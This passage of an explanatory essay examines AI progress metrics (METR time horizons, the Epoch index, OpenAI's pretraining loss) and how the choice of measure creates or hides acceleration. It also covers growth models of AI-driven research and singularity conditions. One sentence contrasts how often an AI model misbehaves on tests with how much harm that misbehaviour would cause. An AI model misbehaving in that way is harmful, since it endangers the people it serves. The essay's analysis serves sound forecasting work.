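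The two-part model is harder to test than the single sigmoid. Because the reasoning part starts late, it can speed up growth for a while, as happened in 2024. But after June 2026 the reasoning part can at most double, and base ability has little room left to grow. METR found no slowdown in its November update, which counts against the model, but only a few months of releases lie beyond the supposed inflection point. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile any extrapolation from these data is, not to make a precise forecast, and the rapid failure of their own first curve supports their point.

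### Are all doublings equally hard?

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If some doublings add little difficulty, the time horizon will rise quickly through that range and growth will appear to accelerate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's equation with a flexible rising curve, fitted to the data and shared by every system. Their fuller version used item-response theory, a statistical method used for standardized exams that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together.

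To test the new models, they divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks and split the families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. Both new models beat the best version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures.

The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction changes the results most for GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and barely changes them for the strongest systems.

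Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their results make it unlikely that the flat stretch explains the faster growth since 2023. They compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of each system's ability, which do not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption had in effect averaged out the flat stretch, so its chart tracks ability better than it tracks the time horizon in the strict sense.

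The tasks they studied take at most about 30 hours, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon is longer. They warn that longer tasks may not follow the same line. The horizon will appear to speed up if the new tasks contain another flat stretch and slow down if they contain a steep one. The 3.6-month doubling time depends partly on these longer tasks, which is a good reason not to treat it as the next point in the older series.

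### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item-response theory, to combine many benchmarks into a single score. The score has no unit such as hours, so it has no meaningful doubling time, and its growth is judged by whether the best score rises in a straight line. Both the index and METR's method are based on the odds of success, so a straight line in the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon.

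The line has one clear break, in April 2024, after which Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90% faster. It found a similar break in METR's time horizon in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 210 days, ryan_greenblatt's long-run figure, to 150 days. Both breaks roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a shift toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score.

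More frequent releases can look like faster progress, because each new record arrives sooner. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between successive records so that the number of releases matters less. The main conclusions held in all four. However, the breaks in the index and the time horizon are not independent evidence, because both measures cover many of the same systems and mostly use tasks that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning helps most.

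Plotting each company's scores separately suggests an abrupt increase in slope rather than a gradual one. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist pointed out that only OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's stayed on their earlier trend until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. As far as the sparse data can show, each company's trend is roughly straight before and after its change in slope.

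If companies speed up at different times, the overall record can look smoothly curved. Suppose one company goes from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and a rival goes from 10 to 20 points a year in late 2025 and soon takes the lead. The best score will rise by 8, then 16, then 20 points a year, and an accelerating curve will fit it well, even though neither company sped up more than once. The second increase in pace, from 16 to 20 points a year, is only 25%. As nostalgebraist notes, two successive doublings by different companies do not make the frontier four times as fast.

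The break in Anthropic's trend could still be the start of a continuing acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress with access to internal information. The central estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the index, is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The interval is roughly 1.3 to 3, relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got large-scale reinforcement learning working later than OpenAI did. The rate of progress could keep rising if METR is right, but it should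 settle at its new level if nostalgebraist is.

The scores are not enough to decide between the two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well. Outsiders cannot do much more to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

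The public index is of little use for judging growth in the most recent months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's interval for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about seven points wide, which is more than the four-point gap between Astra and Sol. Errors of that size would hide a modest change in slope over a few months.

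### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining loss, which is not based on performance on tasks. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later use reinforcement learning to make it a useful assistant. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the logarithm of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words, or pieces of words, that the model is choosing between at each step.

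In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses over time, meeting at a break date. In this fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these rates lower perplexity by about 2% and 14% a year.

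The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

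The other possibility is that the acceleration is real but temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. The individual scores fit this account. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI had therefore reached GPT-5.5's level of loss by early 2025, and part of the fall in 2026 only returned its main models to that level.

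Anthropic's loss curve also suggests that the break in OpenAI's curve was partly specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve in December. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their rates can't be compared.

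Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, as happened at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025. Kaplan similarly says that reinforcement learning brought Anthropic large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not imply that capability accelerated by the same factor.

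The fit also doesn't point to a singularity date. Loss cannot fall below zero, and in practice its floor is higher, because no model can predict text perfectly. The fit could not have revealed a continuous bend, since Cotra and Denain joined two straight lines and less than a year of data lies beyond the join. But a long flat stretch followed by a sudden fall looks much more like a break than a continuous bend. If gw is right about the cause, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

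## Does the shape of the curve depend on what is measured?

Yes, the same progress can be steady on one measure, exponential on another and levelling off on a third, so whether a technology is accelerating depends partly on the measure chosen. A singularity date is harder to create or remove by changing units, but some measures reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Adding several series together can also produce acceleration that none of them shows alone.

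### Chess ratings

The Elo rating system predicts the result of a chess game from the difference between the two players' ratings. Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on self-reinforcing AI research, points out that an Elo rating is just the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, then

chance that player 1 wins = γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂)

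*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength and a single draw decides the game. A player's odds of winning are their strength divided by their opponent's.

A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points. Suppose that a program gains 60 points a year on an opponent who never improves, and that no games are drawn.

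| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 12 | 720 | 63 to 1 | 98.4% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead rises in a straight line, the odds of winning double every two years, and the probability of winning flattens out. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord complains that some papers therefore describe chess as a field where AI progresses only linearly, unlike in other fields. Those papers could equally have called the progress exponential if they had measured it in odds.

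The best measure depends on what the program is for. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so further gains in strength make almost no difference to someone who only wants to beat humans. They still matter in a match between two programs.

METR's time horizon has the same ambiguity, with tasks in place of opponents. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores use a log-odds scale, as Elo does, and almost match the logarithm of METR's horizons. The same record is therefore roughly linear in ability and exponential in hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this match was not guaranteed, because it requires difficulty to rise almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A time horizon is also a poor guide to ability where human time does not predict AI success. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a low correlation between human time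 and AI success, so a tenfold longer horizon there might reflect hardly any gain in ability.

Another limitation of ability scores is that their growth rates depend on an arbitrary zero point. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the scores as an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios, including growth rates, are not. Celsius is also an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If a score goes from 110 to 120 to 130, it grows by 9% and then 8%. Moving the zero point by 100 turns the same scores into 10, 20 and 30, which grow by 100% and then 50%.

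Moving the zero point can even turn a constant growth rate into a rising one. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 grows by 100% at every step. Adding 100 to each value gives 101, 102, 104, 108, and the growth rate then rises from about 1% to 2% to 4%.

### What a logarithm can remove

Growth that is superexponential on one measure may not be superexponential on another. For example, taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into roughly an ordinary exponential. The curve e^(0.05t²), from the earlier example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, becomes 0.05t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. Ord gives a case where even the direction of the bend changes. A score that rises as t¹⁰ keeps getting steeper, while its logarithm, 10·log t, gets flatter.

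But taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove its singularity date. If the quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. In the worked example, y = 100/(2030−t), the base-2 logarithm of y goes up by one each time y doubles. Since y doubles infinitely many times before 2030, its logarithm also reaches infinity in 2030. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Analysts who use similar measures may disagree about whether growth is superexponential, but they should agree about whether it has a singularity.

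This is less helpful with real data, because a logarithm climbs so slowly. One second before the start of 2030, y would be about 3 billion but its base-2 logarithm only about 32. Taking logarithms can also shift the estimated date, even though the true date stays the same. The logarithms of the values for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020 are 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3. A straight line fitted to their reciprocals reaches zero in about 2039, nine years too late, because the logarithm of a simple hyperbola is not itself a simple hyperbola.

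### Singularities that come from the unit

Most hyperbolic trends have to break down before their singularity date, but some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Engineers often rate equipment by its mean time between failures, which, as Ord points out, becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. That level of reliability is rare but not paradoxical.

To apply the worked example to such a case, let y be the average number of tasks a machine attempts per failure, so that its failure rate is 1/y.

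| Year | Tasks per failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 2010 | 5 | 20% |
| 2020 | 10 | 10% |
| 2029 | 100 | 1% |
| 2030 | infinite | 0% |

The hyperbola's shrinking doubling times and final vertical climb come from a failure rate that falls by one percentage point a year.

Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

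Ord considers METR's time horizon "somewhat like" a mean time between failures. A simple model that Fogelson and colleagues describe shows why. Suppose a task takes n steps and the AI has an independent chance ε of failing at each one. Its chance of completing the task is (1−ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

n = log p/log(1−ε) ≈ −log p/ε

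For a 50% success rate, the number of steps n in a task is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error rate per step. An error rate of 1% allows tasks of about 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% allows about 690. The shape of the time-horizon curve depends on how the error rate falls. If it halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially and stays finite. If it falls linearly to zero, the horizon follows a hyperbola, with a singularity when the error rate reaches zero.

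Fogelson and colleagues expect exponential growth because errors typically fall as a power of training compute, which has grown exponentially. This explains the shape of METR's trend better than its speed. By their rough estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so that increase would take almost three years, but the time horizon has been doubling within months. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning would have to account for most of the difference, unless the model is too simple.

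Ord describes an infinite time horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are. This would be much less than infinite intelligence, because such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

METR's formula gives the 50% horizon as 2^(a/b), where b measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If b fell to zero while a stayed positive, the horizon would be infinite. A system could meet this condition without being perfectly reliable, for example by succeeding at 60% of tasks at every length.

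### Tests with a maximum score

Reliability cannot exceed 100%, while the mean time between failures has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues found similar pairs of measures throughout AI research. They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same AI coding tools. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. The other wants to hand over the longest task the tools can complete at a tolerable error rate. As the tools approach perfection on short batches, the first engineer notices less and less improvement, while the second keeps benefiting.

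A maximum score distorts a trend at both ends. Suppose the odds that an AI system answers a typical test question correctly double every year, starting at 1 to 99. Its score starts at 1% and rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14% and 24% over the first five years. It passes 50% in the seventh year and then rises more slowly, reaching 72%, 84% and 91% in the next three. On the log-odds scale, ability rises by the same amount every year. But the first few scores alone would suggest rapid exponential growth, and the last few alone would suggest a plateau.

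When a test score is close to the maximum, the error rate is more informative than the score. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, but each step cuts the number of errors tenfold. Engineers call this counting the "nines" of reliability. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, so it can keep growing when the test score barely rises.

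The choice of measure can also determine whether things seem to be getting better or worse. Fogelson and colleagues contrast how often an AI model misbehaves on a test with how much harm its misbehaviour would cause. If the frequency halved every year while the damage per incident tripled, expected harm would rise by 50% a year even as the test results improved.

### Adding series together

Suppose two technologies do the same job. The first starts at 1 and doubles every four years, while the second starts at 0.001 and doubles every year. Each grows at a constant percentage rate, but the growth rate of their total rises over time.

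| Year | Slow technology | Fast technology | Total | Doubling time of total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 13 | 33 | 46 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 32 | 1,049 | 1,081 | 1.02 |

At first the fast technology is too small to have much effect on the total. It overtakes the slow one after about 13 years, when 2^(3t/4) reaches 1,000, and then dominates the total. The total's doubling time falls from almost four years towards one year but never goes below that, so there is no singularity.

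An analyst could easily find one anyway. Between years 10 and 15, the doubling time drops by about 1.5 years, and at that rate it would reach zero in year 19. But the total in year 20 is about 1,081, and the doubling time has almost stopped changing.

This happens because the growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their current sizes. The faster part becomes a larger share of the total, so the average rises towards that part's rate. Any sum of exponentials with different growth rates therefore accelerates, but it never grows faster than its fastest part. Adding 100 to an exponential had the same effect because the constant is a part that doesn't grow.

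When an index combines measures with different units, the timing of the acceleration depends on the weights. Counting the fast technology ten times as heavily moves the crossover from year 13 to year 9. Taking the geometric mean of the two series instead of adding them removes the acceleration, and the index then doubles every 1.6 years throughout.

In the earlier comparison, only the world's total computing capacity had a doubling time that fell at every step, and that series is a sum over many kinds of device. Its doubling time fell only half as much at the second step as at the first, similar to how the doubling time in this example levels off in the later years. A changing mix of devices could therefore explain the acceleration, but the series is too short to confirm this.

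### Five measures of AI progress and one date

Cam Pedersen's half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows how much these choices affect a singularity date. Pedersen used five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by AI, taken from figures for the coding assistant Copilot
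- the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour posted in the previous twelve months on arXiv, a site where researchers share their papers

Pedersen fitted five hyperbolas, each with an added constant. Only the one for the number of papers had a finite best-fitting date at which the curve goes to infinity, in July 2034. Straight lines fitted the capability and cost measures better, so Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating.

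The conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because most of the other measures had little chance of bending upward. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already above 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3% and o1 scored 91.8%, a gain of only 3.5 points even though o1 made 30% fewer errors. The share of code written by AI can't exceed 100% either, and that series had just two data points, so a hyperbola with two adjustable constants would pass exactly through both, whatever its singularity date.

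Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar before fitting. This was reasonable because the values spanned five powers of ten, and one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. But a straight line through logarithms means exponential growth in the original measure, so the cost series does not show that progress was linear.

The time between releases is ambiguous in a different way. If it shrinks steadily from 100 days to 80, 60, 40 and 20, plotting the days saved gives a straight line, but plotting releases per year gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity when the gap reaches zero.

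Pedersen did not take logarithms of the count of papers, but doing so would be a useful test of its singularity date. If the count grew exponentially, its logarithms would lie on a straight line and the finite date would disappear. If the count followed a hyperbola, Ord's result implies that its logarithm would have the same singularity date, and a fit to clean enough data should still bend towards a finite date.

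Pedersen also rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1. This was harmless when looking for a date in each series separately, because it changes only the two constants of the hyperbola. The worked example's values of 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.11, 0.33 and 1, which still lie on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Rescaling would matter in a fit without the added constant, because the lowest value becomes zero, which has no reciprocal or logarithm. It would also matter in a fit that added up the errors of all five series to find one shared date, because the new scales determine how much each series counts.

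After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because it depended entirely on the count of papers. That count measures how much researchers write about a subject, which can increase because the field grows or a word becomes fashionable, even if AI systems become no more capable.

Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities sped up in 2024 on its own index and on METR's time horizon, but it found no sign of acceleration on a coding test called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on the test may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

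## What could make technological progress keep accelerating?

Technological progress keeps accelerating when better technology increases the effort put into further improvements by more than enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. For most of history, the extra effort came from a growing population. In future, it could come from AI systems that do research. A fitted hyperbola is a better guide to the future if a mechanism like this explains it, because we then know what has to continue for the curve to continue.

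### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of population and technology since prehistory. According to Forethought's summary, Kremer found that the population growth rate over the past million years was roughly proportional to the population's size. A simple version of the model produces this pattern from only two assumptions.

The first concerns ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage for everybody, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to the population L:

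dA/dt = g·L·A

The constant g measures how inventive people are. If L never changed, this would be ordinary exponential growth.

The second assumption is that food production limits population. Each extra worker on a fixed amount of land adds less output than the one before, so suppose output is A·√L, where A is the level of technology and L is the population. Output per person is then A/√L. Before modern times, whenever output per person rose above subsistence, people had more surviving children, and the larger population brought output per person back down. If A/√L always returns to the same level, L must grow as the square of A, so doubling technology allows the same land to support four times as many people.

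The population therefore grows at twice the rate of technology, or 2g·L, which gives

dL/dt = 2g·L²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, the simple hyperbola. Replacing the square root with another power changes the coefficient but leaves the exponent at 2. Technology also grows hyperbolically. Since L is proportional to A², dA/dt is proportional to A³, so r = 3 and A has the same singularity date as L.

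Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, according to a report by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, so the loop broke and more output no longer led to more people. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. The model accounts for both the acceleration and its end, although economists already knew about both when they chose this explanation.

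The constant 2% growth rate is still a problem for the first assumption. The number of researchers, L, kept growing exponentially through the twentieth century. If L grows exponentially in dA/dt = g·L·A, then A grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and its growth rate should have kept rising. Something must have offset the extra researchers.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this:

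dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The Box-Cox curve also uses the letters λ and β, but for unrelated quantities. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for the easiest ideas running out. If β is ½, the same researchers improve a technology half as fast, in percentage terms, once it is four times as good.

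With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate

g = λn/β

At that rate, the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty. Exponential growth no longer requires r to be exactly 1, because it comes from the exponential growth in researchers. Open Philanthropy puts about 75% probability on models of this kind explaining the recent period. These models imply that growth will slow as the world's population levels off.

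A 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto produces steady growth in a different way. In the model, research has increasing returns, which would normally produce a singularity, but new firms keep entering the market, which spreads research more thinly across firms. Open Philanthropy finds this less convincing, partly because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured the rising difficulty using research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

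Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on the size of β compared with λ, so these findings alone do not rule it out. Jones's formula gives the ratio as λ/β = g/n. For chips, research effort grew 18-fold over about forty years, or 7% a year, while transistor counts doubled every two years, or 35% a year (both logarithmic rates), so λ is about five times β. For the whole economy, output per person grew at 2% a year while the number of researchers grew at around 5%, so λ is less than half of β.

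The 18-fold increase in researchers is large, but it is far smaller than the millionfold improvement in chips, about twenty doublings, that it helped produce. This comparison probably makes chip research look more productive than it was, because other inputs grew too. In a 2004 article quoted by Nagy and colleagues, Jurvetson noted that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

### AI in place of researchers

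Recent models of AI research adapt Jones's equation by letting AI supply the labour. In the version that Forethought describes, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the total research labour is the computing power C multiplied by A. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

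If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β.

For example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. Each time A doubles, the additional labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.41. Growth is then 23% faster, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about 5.3 years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

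It is uncertain whether AI research falls in the hyperbolic region. AI software would be well inside it if it improved as chips have, but well outside if it behaved like the economy as a whole. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Naam adds that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

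A loop too weak for a singularity can still speed up progress a lot. If computing power grows at a steady rate c and λ is smaller than β, Jones's equation with AI labour settles at

g = λc/(β − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the growth rate would be 1.67c with AI doing the research, compared with 0.63c with human researchers whose numbers grew at the same rate c. Handing research over to AI would in this case make growth about 2.7 times as fast. Growth would look superexponential during the handover, then stay exponential at the faster rate.

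The equation also assumes that AI can do all the research. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks may limit how fast research goes, which is one of the main objections Open Philanthropy considers. Because A is efficiency, a singularity in this model means unlimited research labour at a fixed level of ability. Forethought treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

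A similar loop could operate outside research. More machines produce more output, and people can invest that output in more machines. This loop doesn't normally sustain growth, because each new machine adds less when there are too few workers to use it. If AI could replace the workers, this limit would disappear, and many standard growth models predict that growth would become explosive.

### Growth between exponential and hyperbolic

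These models all use a power of A, and with a power any exponent above 1 gives a singularity date. Toby Ord, in the Forethought essay, asks what happens for a general equation dA/dt = f(A). Adding up the time for each small step, as before, gives the time from the starting value A₀ to infinity:

t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth has a singularity date if this integral is finite and f(A) is positive throughout. For f(A) = A^r with r above 1, the integral equals A₀^(1−r)/(r−1), which is finite.

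For f(A) = A·log A, which produces double-exponential growth, the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A). This increases extremely slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. A squares every 0.69 years, so starting from 10 it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals.

The curve for f(A) = A^1.1, also starting from 10, reaches only about 200 after 2.1 years, when the first curve has reached 100 million. But it becomes infinite after 7.9 years, when the first curve has a value with about 2,800 digits. The first curve never becomes infinite, even though it grows far faster in the early years.

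For this reason Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless the form of f(A) is already known. A shortfall in one range can be offset in another. Measuring r above 1 over some stretch of progress is only limited evidence for a singularity.

The equation with A·log A could arise in AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from each other, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of A. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since slightly more duplicated work would push growth back below that rate. Some curves other than hyperbolas also have a singularity. For f(A) = A·(log A)², the integral is 1/log A₀, and the curve overtakes every hyperbola with the same or a later singularity date before becoming infinite.

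### The time each round takes

Ord's second correction has a larger effect. In a differential equation, every improvement immediately starts to produce further improvements. In practice, the process moves in rounds, because an AI system has to help design its successor, and the successor has to be trained before it can help with the next one.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker works the same way. When they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but the equivalent steps in AI research can last months or years.

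If A grows continuously at the rate f(A) = A², starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in rounds that each take one unit of time and add A² to A, its first values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is roughly double-exponential growth. A finite number of rounds can only reach a finite value, however fast f(A) grows.

Ord therefore focuses on the generation time, the length of a round. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough to guarantee this. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, and the nth 1/n years, then a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times shrink just fast enough for the total to be finite,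 at about 101 years.

The gain in each round matters much less. It only has to be large enough for A to pass every level eventually. Adding 1 to A each round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round. In Ord's comparison, a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every round, with generation times of 1/n, never reaches a singularity. A loop that adds only 1/n in the nth round reaches one if its generation times are 1/n^1.01.

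A doubling time that falls towards zero is not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic. If each round takes a year and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. There is still no singularity, because the doubling time halves once a year rather than each time A doubles.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a loop that does meet the condition. AIs take over the research behind Moore's law, and they run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the speed need not double each round, and that growth with the square of the number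 of rounds would be enough.

This singularity would be delayed, but not prevented, if new ideas became harder to find. If sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers after about twenty doublings, each doubling took about 16% more research than the last. Adding that increase to Solomonoff's example moves the singularity from 4 years away to about 4.7.

The singularity disappears if each round of designing and making new chips has a minimum length. The next table gives computing speed, as a multiple of the starting speed, for minimums of three and six months.

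| Years since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 64 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 256 |

The columns are identical for the first three and a half years. An analyst with only those data would have good reason to fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 4, and would even be right about the mechanism. But if each doubling takes at least three months, growth becomes exponential at 16-fold a year, which is still much faster than before.

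Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each round of AI improvement. Developing a successor to the light-based machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Ord expects slow exponential growth, then a superexponential stretch as AI shortens the rounds, then fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau. Because this path depends on how short the rounds can become, he suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each round takes, which he calls the generation time.

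### A hyperbola without feedback

Hyperbolic growth can also arise without any feedback. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the Box-Cox curve from the timing of record-breaking innovations. From here on, λ and β again denote the parameters of that curve.

They start with cost, which is one divided by performance, and let F(t) be the probability that an innovation has arrived by time t. They assume that cost depends on time only through F and falls as F rises. They also assume that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probability that two independent innovations have both arrived is the product of their separate probabilities, and the function that turns products into sums is the logarithm. Up to a constant, therefore, cost is −log F(t), and performance is

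y(t) = −1/log F(t)

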